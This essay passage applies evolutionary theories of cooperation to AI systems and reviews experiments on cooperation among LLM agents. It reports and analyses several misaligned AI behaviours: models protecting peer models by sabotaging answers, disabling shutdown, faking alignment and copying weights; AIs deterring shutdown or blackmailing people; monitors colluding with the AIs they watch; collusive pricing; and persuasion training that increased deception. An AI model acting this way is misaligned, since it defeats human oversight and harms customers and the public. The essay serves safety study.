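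The condition for direct reciprocity is the threshold for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, (T − R)/(T − P), with T = 3, R = 2 and P = 0. In indirect reciprocity, cooperators refuse to help anyone they know to be a defector. A defector among cooperators then averages 3(1 − *q*), while a cooperator gets 2.

Network reciprocity and group selection take longer to derive, and both derivations assume that payoffs only slightly affect who reproduces. In the network model, individuals interact only with their neighbours, and when one dies, its neighbours compete to fill the gap. Cooperators survive by forming clusters in which they mostly help each other. In the group model, defectors reproduce faster than cooperators inside any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow and split faster. Whenever a group splits, another dies out.

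The rules also differ in how easily cooperation gets started. Once the condition for kin selection, network reciprocity or group selection holds, cooperators do better than defectors however rare they are. Under direct reciprocity, tit-for-tat must still reach a minimum share of the population before it does better than defection, as in the earlier six-round example. Indirect reciprocity has the same requirement, because Nowak's payoffs for the two kinds of reciprocity differ only by a constant factor. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths’*, concluded that the five rules contain only four distinct ways of easing the dilemma.

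Hendrycks's textbook covers four of Nowak's mechanisms, omits network reciprocity, and adds institutions such as governments. The summary of an online appendix, AI Safety Book's *Other Cooperation Mechanisms*, doesn't list network reciprocity either. It lists the veil of ignorance (choosing rules without knowing what position you will hold under them) and Herbert Simon's idea about how altruism can survive selection.

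### Relatives and copies

Long-tailed tits often help to feed chicks that aren't their own. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, showed that helpers are less likely to survive as a result, so their help is altruistic in the biological sense. They also noted that hardly anyone had tested Hamilton's rule in cooperatively breeding vertebrates. The harm to helpers and the benefit to those they help are very hard to measure in the wild.

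Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided this problem by evolving simulated robots. Groups of eight pushed food items to a wall, and each robot either kept the reward or shared it among the other seven. A neural network with 33 connections controlled each robot. They set the costs and benefits themselves, and varied relatedness by filling the groups with different mixtures of clones. They tested 25 combinations of these settings, each in 20 populations over 500 generations. At first the robots shared about half of the food they delivered. By the end they shared nearly all of it when *r* was greater than *c*/*b*, and almost none when *r* was smaller. Altruism can therefore evolve in machines too simple to understand what they are doing.

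Two copies of the same AI model are like clones, with a relatedness (*r*) of 1. Hamilton's rule would favour any help that gave the copy more than the helper lost. Between AIs and people, *r* is close to zero, so no realistic benefit would be large enough for the rule to favour helping. Hendrycks remarked in his 2023 paper that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. (The paper states Hamilton's inequality backwards, but the textbook states it correctly.) He worries about nepotism, in which AIs share resources with their own variants and leave everyone else out.

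But the rule predicts what will spread only if helping affects which variants get copied. The robot experiment was designed so that it did. Companies today run many copies of a model because customers pay for it, whether or not the copies help each other, so identical software alone is a weak reason to expect nepotism. The pressure towards nepotism would be much stronger if AIs decided which models to deploy or how to divide computing power, because a model that favoured its own copies would then have more of them.

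Copies might also cooperate without any selection, by reasoning that they will choose alike. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that this could apply to systems trained in the same way on similar data, and that different people may use near-copies of one program to act for them. They add that researchers have only preliminary results on how to build agents that reason like this. Still, a company that had one copy of a model check another's work would risk the two cooperating with each other, and it could avoid that risk by using a different model as the checker.

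### Returned favours

Cooperation among unrelated animals is harder to explain. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) describes simulated robots that couldn't remember past encounters, and so couldn't return favours. Robots paired with clones evolved to help, while those paired with strangers actively avoided helping.

Some animals seem to return favours. Reindeer mothers sometimes nurse one another's calves, and *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity and generalized reciprocity decision rules* (2023) argues that they help mothers who have helped them, and are also more willing to help any other mother after being helped. Humans cooperate much more widely. According to *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (2024), kinship is an important predictor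 of who helps whom, but people's cooperation extends well beyond their families.

AIs that dealt with each other regularly could easily meet the condition on *w*. Hendrycks doubts that people would benefit, and notes that people themselves rarely cooperate with ravens. A person may take hours to return a favour that another AI could return in seconds, so an AI that helped people would give up more profitable dealings with other AIs. If this raised the cost of helping a person from 1 to 2.7 in the worked case, the AI would need to be more than 90 percent sure of another round. If the cost rose above 3, no amount of repetition would make helping worthwhile.

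Greater ability doesn't by itself remove the gains from trade, however. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. People also control electricity, chips and legal permission to operate, all of which AIs currently need. The argument becomes much stronger if AIs could get these things for themselves. People might still have something to sell, but it could be worth too little to live on, and trade wouldn't protect them from AIs that found it easier to take what they wanted.

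Reciprocity could also turn people against each other. Hendrycks imagines autonomous AIs causing a catastrophe and governments agreeing to shut them down. The AIs then offer rewards to any state that shelters them, much as the leaders of a coup promise favours to whoever joins early. Each state that accepts makes the AIs look more likely to win, which gives the next state more reason to accept. All the states would be better off if none accepted, so the AIs would have created a collective action problem by being good at keeping bargains.

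### Reputations

Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to money, because a good reputation earned by helping one person can bring help from another. Cleaner fish are a simple animal example of indirect reciprocity. They can eat the parasites on larger fish or cheat by eating the mucus that protects their skin, and the larger fish prefer cleaners they have seen behaving well. People use gossip and online reviews to judge reputations.

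For AIs, meeting the condition on *q* depends partly on record-keeping. Software can log every interaction and share the log instantly, so *q* could be very high. But a reputation is useful only if a model's name and behaviour stay linked, and a developer can change a model's behaviour overnight without renaming it, or release the same model under a new name.

Cooperation also depends on what the community counts as good behaviour. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found that a strict norm evolved in their model. Individuals earn a good reputation by helping those with good reputations or refusing to help those with bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. This norm sustains cooperation very well, but it would be dangerous for anyone judged to be bad. If AIs judged each other this way and classed humans as bad partners, an AI would damage its own reputation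 by helping us.

Hendrycks adds that reputations can reward ruthlessness. An army known for extreme reprisals may deter attack, and an AI could deter people from switching it off in the same way. People who care about their reputations are also vulnerable to blackmail, for instance by an AI with access to their private messages.

Some theorists think that human morality grew out of cooperation problems. On this view, kinship produced duties to family, exchange produced gratitude and revenge, and conflict over resources produced ideas of fairness and property. If so, AIs that faced different problems might develop a different morality. Hendrycks argues that we can count on advanced AIs to become moral by reasoning only if reason can discover moral truths, these truths are good for humans when AIs apply them, and AIs that know them will act on them. A utilitarian AI, for example, might conclude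 that it could create more happiness by replacing humans.

### Networks

Experiments with people give network reciprocity only limited support. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed games in which 400 people played a Prisoner's Dilemma on a square grid, some with fixed neighbours and some with neighbours who changed every round. Experiments of this kind have found much less cooperation than the models predict. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, put groups of 24 people in five different networks and found that the network's shape had no significant effect on average contributions.

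*Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (2021), a review, suggests as possible explanations that the stakes were too low and that people learn from each other that free riding pays. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017) reports that fixed networks helped in simulations when each player had two neighbours and the benefit was six times the cost, but not when it was only twice the cost. Experiments with people had already shown the same pattern. It fits Nowak's rule, since the ratio of benefit to cost exceeded the number of neighbours only in the first case.

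The rule may matter less for AIs that can deal with thousands of others. For an agent with 1,000 neighbours, the benefit of cooperating would have to be more than 1,000 times the cost. That gives Hendrycks a fair reason to leave the mechanism out, but its dependence on the number of neighbours also makes it interesting to engineers, who can decide which agents are connected. Giving each agent a few fixed connections would tend to help cooperation. This could be good or bad, since a cluster of cooperating AIs could exclude people.

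### Groups, and a dispute among biologists

Group selection has been controversial since the 1960s. Critics pointed out that selfish members would usually spread inside a group long before the group's success made a difference. Chimpanzees may be an exception, since they cooperate within their troops and make lethal attacks on other troops, but biologists disagree about whether group selection explains this behavior.

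The dispute resumed in 2010, when Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson, who had helped to popularise kin selection decades earlier, argued in *Nature* that biologists didn't need its mathematics, even to explain ants and bees. They argued that Hamilton's rule depends on restrictive assumptions and that ordinary models of natural selection in structured populations give better explanations. The next year, more than 130 biologists signed a reply saying that the three had misunderstood the theory and ignored its successes, such as its predictions about the ratio of males to females in insect colonies.

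Part of this quarrel is about which description to use. Nowak's supporting notes from 2006 show that his payoffs for group selection have the same form as those for kin selection if *r* = *m*/(*m* + *n*), where *m* is the number of groups and *n* is the maximum group size. A hundred groups of up to a hundred members behave like a population of siblings. In both descriptions, cooperation spreads because the benefits of helping fall mainly on other helpers. Hamilton's rule also predicted the results of the robot experiment, even though mutations often had large effects and genes interacted in complicated ways. But Waibel and colleagues had designed the costs and benefits to add up simply, so their experiment doesn't settle whether the rule works when costs and benefits combine in more complicated ways.

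For AIs, whether teams would survive or fail as units matters more than which side is right. Hendrycks imagines companies staffed by AIs, in which the teams that work together best drive the others out of business. Movement between teams would weaken this effect. When Nowak allows for migration, the condition becomes *b*/*c* > 1 + *μ* + *n*/*m*, where *μ* is the average number of newcomers a group accepts in its lifetime. In the worked case, an average of two newcomers per group would rule out cooperation by this route, however small the groups are. Companies that freely copied agents from one another would easily exceed that number.

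Where group selection did work, it would reward loyalty to the team and could reward hostility to outsiders. Hendrycks expects all-AI teams to beat mixed teams of humans and AIs unless the humans add something of value. All-AI teams could plausibly be faster and cheaper, but customers or the law may require a human in charge, in which case mixed teams would survive.

### Institutions

Hendrycks illustrates the role of institutions with the psychologist Steven Pinker's "Pacifist's dilemma". Suppose peace is worth 5 to each of two neighbours, a successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker and −100 to the victim, and war is worth −50 to each. Attacking is then the dominant strategy. Now suppose a government fines anyone who attacks a peaceful neighbour 15, and fines both sides 200 each if they fight. The payoff for a successful attack falls from 10 to −5, and the payoff for war falls from −50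 to −250, so peace is the better choice whatever the other neighbour does.

Hendrycks's own table for the case without a government adds 100 to the value of peace to account for the profits of trade. This makes peace the best response to a peaceful neighbour, so his version is a Stag Hunt even without a government. Its lesson is also more hopeful, because trade provides some of the incentive for peace that a government would otherwise have to provide.

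Nowak doesn't count punishment as a mechanism for the evolution of cooperation. It can increase cooperation, but punishing leaves the punisher worse off, and the models he knew of relied on reputation, networks or group selection to explain why anyone would do it. An institution that relies on punishment therefore needs cooperation to get started.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm described how people managed this without a government. In many hunter-gatherer bands, the members ridicule a man who tries to dominate them, then ostracise him, and in extreme cases execute him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the other members jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. In *Moral Origins* (2012), which is on the reading list of AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems*, he argued that generations of such punishment favoured people with self-control and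 a conscience. His evidence comes largely from bands that anthropologists have visited recently. It is good evidence that ordinary people can restrain a bully together, but less direct evidence of how our ancestors evolved.

Hendrycks considers this one of the more promising mechanisms, and suggests that a coalition of AIs, which the textbook calls an "AI Leviathan", could restrain selfish ones. In Boehm's bands, though, a few armed hunters can kill the strongest man, whereas one AI might become more powerful than all the others combined. If the coalition succeeded, people would depend on its goodwill. Hendrycks warns that its members could collude in secret, or that power could become concentrated in a few AIs at the top, and he says that people's relationship with it must be "symbiotic and transparent". He doesn't explain how people would enforce that condition against a coalition strong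 enough to control every other AI.

### When cooperation among AIs is bad for people

AI Safety Book's *Cooperation* tells students that making AIs cooperative is "not an unalloyed good", and its review questions ask how each mechanism might backfire. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), an early research agenda for the field, had already called for work on the downsides of cooperative skills, including exclusion and coercion.

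People sometimes clearly want AIs to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service which is only as good as its worse half. Each agent picks a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. Its payoff is the quality of the whole service, plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one, or 2 if the parts are equal. When both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. At every level above 0, each agent gains by going one lower than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each a payoff of 2. The public gets a useless service because the agents can't cooperate, even though both care a good deal about quality.

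Whether cooperation helps or harms people depends on what the cooperators do together. Customers lose, for example, if sellers' pricing programs learn to keep prices high together. Cooperation among the cells of a tumour is similarly bad for the patient, and *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* (2023) considers how Nowak's five mechanisms might explain it.

This matters for safety because some plans depend on AIs not cooperating with each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention schemes that set AI systems against each other, such as debates between two AIs with a human judge. If the debaters colluded, the judge would learn little. People would also learn little from an AI monitor that colluded with the AI it was monitoring.

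Nowak's conditions suggest some precautions. A company could lower *r* by choosing a monitor that isn't a near-copy of the system it watches. It could lower *w* by rotating which monitor watches which system, and lower *q* by hiding the AIs' identities from each other while keeping full records for its own staff. These measures depend on the analogy with evolution holding, and an AI that could recognise another's writing style might defeat some of them. They would also hinder useful teamwork, so they make most sense where the AIs are supposed to check each other.

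A more ambitious approach is to get AIs to cooperate with people as well as with each other. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that an AI might learn loyalty or reciprocity towards the agents that allowed it to exist, which would include humans. It also notes that developers can train several AIs together until they cooperate, but the training process doesn't control the people who work with those AIs. Methods that train every party at once could therefore make AIs much better at cooperating with each other but hardly any better at cooperating with people.

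## What experiments with groups of AI agents have found

Nowak's conditions describe when cooperation would spread in an idealised population. Since 2024, researchers have been able to simulate such populations with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, as the players. Each model receives the rules and the history of play as text and produces a move, often after some written reasoning.

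### Reputation across generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would build a system of reputations. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds. In each round they pair up, and one agent in each pair can give units to the other, who receives double the amount. No two agents meet twice, so nobody can return a favour directly. But the giver can see how much its partner gave last time, and how much the recipient of that gift had given before, up to three links back.

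At the end of each game, the six richest agents survive, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations. If every agent always gave away everything, the average agent would finish a game with 30,720 units.

Only the Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations became more cooperative on average across five runs per model. Gemini 1.5 Flash made little progress, and GPT-4o became less generous. Even with Claude, only three of the five runs succeeded. In those three, the first generation gave away at least 50 percent on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation, like tit-for-tat, needs a minimum initial level to spread, though five runs are too few to identify that level.

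In another version of the experiment, agents could punish a partner by spending units to destroy some of the partner's. Populations of Claude agents became richer with this option, though they used it in fewer than one encounter in a thousand. Populations of Gemini agents used it in 14 percent of encounters and became much poorer.

Every agent in a population ran on the same model, and only the written strategies evolved. The experiment is evidence that some models can build up cooperative norms, but it didn't test whether competition between different models would favour the cooperative ones.

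### A shared lake

The same year, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of shared resources like the fisheries Ostrom studied. A lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, five agents running on the same model decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double in number, up to the limit. When the lake is full, each agent can safely take 10 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. After each harvest, the agents see how much each of them caught and can discuss it and set their own rules. Two other versions use a pasture and a polluted river.

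Most of the 15 models ruined the resource, and several did so in the first month of every run. GPT-4o did best, but its groups lasted the full 12 months in only 8 of 15 runs. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 percent. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined, GPT-4o's groups survived in 5 runs instead of 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Selfishness doesn't explain most of these failures, since even a single owner would lose by emptying the lake in the first month. Piatti and colleagues attribute them mainly to the models' inability to predict the long-term effects of their actions. Groups lasted significantly longer when the prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. But the prompt, as reproduced in the *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also included the largest sustainable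 catch, so some of the improvement may have come from agents not having to calculate it themselves.

Researchers have since tried adding the kinds of institutions Ostrom described. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses GovSim to study agents that govern themselves and cites other projects on elected leaders, sanctions and reputation.

### Returned favours

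Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested direct reciprocity by reviving Axelrod's tournaments. Most of their seven tournaments began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Strategies that scored well gained copies over five phases. After each round, a match had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending, depending on the tournament. With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperation is in theory worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent. So cooperation could be worthwhile when the chance of ending was 10 or 25 percent, but not when it was 75 percent.

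Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as it should in theory. It cooperated in 85 percent of its moves when matches were long, 77 percent when they were shorter, and 2 percent when they usually ended after one round. In the tournament with the shortest matches, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 percent of its moves. By the end of that tournament, GPT-4o mini had died out and Gemini had grown from 2 of the 24 places to 16.

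The extinction was less decisive than it looks, because the two models had similar average scores over the tournament, 2.21 and 2.17 points a move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had deliberately made their selection rule steep. They also ran each tournament only once. In the last tournament, Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku played against one another and two simple programs, and all three models cooperated in more than 92 percent of their moves.

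A much larger survey suggests that these styles don't last from one version of a model to the next. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them repeated for ten rounds. The models were about equally good at coordinating, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive versions, cooperation rose from 8 to 57 percent in Google's Flash models and fell from 50 to 1.5 percent in OpenAI's small models. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time, so size may explain part of the fall.

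The highest and lowest cooperation rates aren't strictly comparable, because the nine strongest models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, and only once in each combination, while the other models also played one another. But even among those other models, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 57 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 percent. A company that replaced one model with another could end up with a very different negotiator, even if the new model was better at everything else.

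The AI players in Affonso's experiment knew which round was the last, when they could defect without risking punishment. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds, whereas people usually do so in 10 to 20 percent. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, so a test that stopped after nine rounds would not have shown the drop.

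### Calculation or memory?

Language models are trained on many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a good result might come from memory. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) makes this objection to earlier tests, which used famous games whose solutions appear thousands of times in training text.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their models were reasoning, because random endings and unfamiliar opponents made it hard to look up the best move. They also collected nearly 32,000 written explanations and had two language models classify a tenth of them. When matches had a 25 percent chance of ending, Gemini cooperated in 63 percent of the sampled moves where it mentioned how long the match might last, and in 82 percent of those where it didn't. This suggests the written reasoning affected the choice. However, the comparison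 covers only 218 moves, and Gemini may have mentioned the match's length mostly when the match was already going badly.

The tournaments make it unlikely that the models were just copying one famous strategy, but they could still have been following a memorised rule, since "defect when the game is nearly over" is a textbook lesson.

Games with new payoffs are a better test because models can't have memorized the answers. For *Equilibrium Residuals*, researchers trained language models on newly generated games. The trained models' solutions stayed consistent when the researchers reordered the options or rescaled the payoffs, as they should if the models were calculating. This is good evidence that language models can learn to solve games, but it doesn't show whether ordinary chatbots do so without this training.

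*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that language models did as well as tit-for-tat or better against 240 classic strategies, but adapted more slowly than people did when a partner switched strategy in the middle of a game. We might expect this if the models rely more on what they learned from the literature than on their opponents' moves.

The wording of a prompt can also change how agents play. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied with the language of the prompt and each agent's assigned personality. Affonso planned to vary the cover story and the stated goal but didn't do so on a large scale. It is therefore safer to treat a cooperation rate as a result for a model with a particular prompt than as a fixed trait of the model.

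### Comparing the remedies

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making it in each player's interest to cooperate. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public-goods game, a game about trusting a partner to share the returns on an investment, and a game in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points.

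Every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected in games played only once. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had already reported free riding by reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer non-reasoning models also defected. Affonso's higher cooperation figures are consistent with this because they come from repeated games.

The researchers then added four mechanisms, one at a time. Repetition and reputation work as described earlier. The other two are institutions whose details the agents proposed and voted on.

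A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who asks it to. Suppose it cooperates if both players use it and defects if only one does. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. If Bob uses the mediator, Alice gets 2 by using it too and at most 1 by playing for herself. If Bob plays for himself and defects, the mediator defects for Alice, so she loses nothing by using it.

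A contract changes the payoffs directly. If anyone who defects must give the other player 2 points, cooperating earns Alice 2 points and defecting earns her 1, whatever Bob does.

In the table, 0 percent is what the players would get if everyone defected, and 100 percent is what they would get if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the results after simulated selection, in which models that scored well became more common.

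| Mechanism | Equal mix of the six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, showing a partner's own record | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, also showing the records of past partners | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Selection eliminated the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, when there was no mechanism to support cooperation, but favoured models that were good at cooperating when there was one. So competition between AI agents can reward cooperation if people set up the right rules first.

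The result is limited, however, because selection acted only on six existing models, so no new variant that was better at cheating could appear. The scores also count only the effects on the players, so a contract between two companies to overcharge their customers would look just as successful.

Reputation worked surprisingly badly, given that it can sustain cooperation in theory. The models even cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) suggests a possible reason. When researchers asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge other players' behaviour, both approved of nearly all cooperation and disapproved of nearly all defection, even when the circumstances might have justified defecting. An agent judged this way would damage its own reputation by refusing to help a cheat. The strict norm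 that Pacheco and colleagues studied avoids this problem by rewarding such refusals.

CoopEval didn't test this explanation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies a different approach, in which agents share their judgements through public gossip.

### Collusion on prices

Sellers who keep prices high together are also cooperating, at their customers' expense. Suppose *n* companies sell the same product and share the profits equally. A company that slightly undercuts the others wins the whole market for one round, but a price war follows and nobody makes a profit after that. Keeping prices high is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 50 percent for two sellers, 67 percent for three and 90 percent for ten. Online shops can change their prices every day, so they would often meet this condition.

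Earlier research showed that simple learning programs can settle on high prices without being told to. But *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that these programs often needed long training and that competitors might exploit them. Language models can set prices without that training. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine models set prices in markets with two or three sellers, and some kept prices above the competitive level.

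This looks like direct reciprocity working well for the sellers, but how often it would happen in real markets is less clear. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, while real competitors use different models, prompts and information. One seller who cares mainly about short-term profits can break up the collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies collusion between different language models, which should be a better guide to real markets than experiments with copies of the same model.

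### Favouring copies and peers

Hendrycks's worry about nepotism raises the question of whether AIs treat other AIs better than outsiders. Here the evidence is recent and somewhat conflicting.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) looked at how far models go along with a majority. The models showed their strongest favouritism towards a consensus of other AIs, though they didn't discount the views of humans. The researchers couldn't tell whether training had caused this favouritism. They warn that training agents in teams could strengthen it, since such training rewards agents for working together.

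*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) found that belonging to the same group had little effect by itself when a decision meant giving something up. Agents favoured their own group because they had seen its members favour each other. When they saw members treat everyone equally, the favouritism almost disappeared, and when they saw members favour the other group, it reversed. This happened in all 15 models. When an individual's record conflicted with its group's, the stronger models relied on the individual's record.

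Chen's results look more like the effects of reputation and conformity than of kinship. They are fairly encouraging, because engineers can influence what agents see each other do. The two papers may be compatible, since an AI loses something by giving another AI a larger share, but not by agreeing with it.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another model without being asked to. The models slipped errors into their answers, disabled shutdown procedures, pretended to be aligned, and copied model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) elsewhere.

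According to Fortune, the researchers suggested that the models might be imitating people's instinct to protect others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". A general aversion to harm should protect people as well as AIs, but solidarity among AIs might not protect people. If models protect unrelated models too, then choosing a monitor from a different company, as Nowak's conditions suggest, won't be enough to prevent collusion.

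None of these experiments tests kin selection, because helping a copy never led to more copies. They show how models treat each other now, which is the behaviour selection would start from.

### Competing for an audience

Most experiments so far have tested whether agents cooperate. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) instead examines how competitive pressure affects a model's honesty. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay on destructive competition.

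El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. They then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, which generally worked better, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each version. GPT-4o checked the messages for falsehoods and other harms.

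The table shows some results for the second method. A win rate above 50 percent means the simulated audience preferred the trained model to the original.

| Task and type of harm | Model | Win rate after training | Harmful messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% |
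| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist language in campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media. Across both training methods, harm increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

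El and Zou's headline figures are relative increases, so they look larger than the changes in the table. Llama's 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing was an increase from 2.3 to 2.6 percent of messages. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, a much more serious change. El and Zou also showed people 925 pairs of Llama's sales pitches, and they preferred the trained model's version 56 percent of the time. This supports the claim that the training made the pitches more persuasive, though only for one model and one task.

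The results are weaker evidence that dishonesty itself increases popularity. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more popular, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Some of the falsehoods may have been a side effect of learning to write more vivid and specific messages. El and Zou also rewarded only popularity, whereas a developer could penalise false claims during training too. The competitive pressure towards dishonesty would then depend on how many customers the honest version lost.

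## How natural selection is extended beyond biology

In their experiment, El and Zou ran the selection themselves, training each model on the messages an audience preferred. Hendrycks makes a broader claim, that natural selection will act on AI systems as companies build, sell and imitate them, even if nobody intends it. He bases this on generalized Darwinism, the view that natural selection can act on anything that varies, carries over into later versions and spreads at different rates, including ideas, companies and software.

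The idea of extending natural selection beyond biology goes back to Darwin, who wrote in 1871 that the survival of "certain favoured words" is natural selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007), he didn't mean this as a metaphor. But he used the idea sparingly. Lewens, in *Cultural Selection* (2024), points out that Darwin used selection to explain how kindness spread from the family to the tribe, but relied on people's reasoning to explain how it could then spread to all humanity.

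### Lewontin's conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they do so. Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve while these conditions hold. Hendrycks calls them variation, differential fitness and retention.

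The conditions don't mention genes, and Lewontin said that offspring could resemble their parents because of culture. The conditions don't require scarcity either. Suppose two strains of bacteria start in equal numbers in more broth than they can use, and one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After two hours the faster strain makes up 80 percent of the population, though neither has taken anything from the other. Similarly, one AI model could come to dominate a growing market without taking any customers from its rivals.

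Fitness also depends on the environment. Lewontin described experiments in which RNA molecules copied themselves in a test tube. When researchers added a chemical that interferes with copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both took one minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

Hendrycks describes the three conditions as necessary and sufficient for natural selection, as Lewontin himself did in a later version quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*. But in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) found cases where all three hold and the mix of traits stays the same. In one of them, a population has three short members and three tall ones. Each leaves one offspring of its own height, except one tall member that leaves seven, of which four are tall and three short. Tall members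 have more offspring on average, and their offspring are taller on average, yet half of the next generation is tall, as before.

This could happen with AI if developers made the largest changes to the most widely copied model when building the next version. We therefore need to know both whether variants in general pass on their traits and how faithfully the successful ones do.

### The Price equation

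In the early 1970s the population geneticist George Price found an equation that keeps track of both things:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*ω*, *z*) + E(*ω* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is a trait, such as height, and Δ*z̄* is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, *ω*, is the number of copies a variant leaves divided by the average number. The covariance, Cov(*ω*, *z*), measures how much fitness and the trait rise and fall together, and is the part of the change due to selection. The last term, often called transmission bias, is the average difference between a variant and its copies, with more weight for variants that leave more copies.

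Suppose three AI variants have trait values of 0, 0.5 and 1, so the average is 0.5. They leave one, two and three exact copies, respectively. The copies' trait values add up to (1 × 0) + (2 × 0.5) + (3 × 1) = 4, so the new average is 4/6, or about 0.67. In the equation, the relative fitnesses are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, their covariance with the trait is about 0.17, and the last term is zero because the copies are exact. This gives the same new average, 0.5 + 0.17 = 0.67. The table shows this case and three others.

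| Copies left by the variants at 0, 0.5 and 1 | Change due to selection | Change in transmission | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, all exact | +0.17 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3, 2, 1, all exact | −0.17 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1, 2, 3, with the trait halved in every copy | +0.17 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2, 2, 2, with the trait halved in every copy | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

In the third case, selection favours the trait, but developers halve it in each new copy, and the average falls. If they reduced it by a quarter instead, the two effects would cancel exactly.

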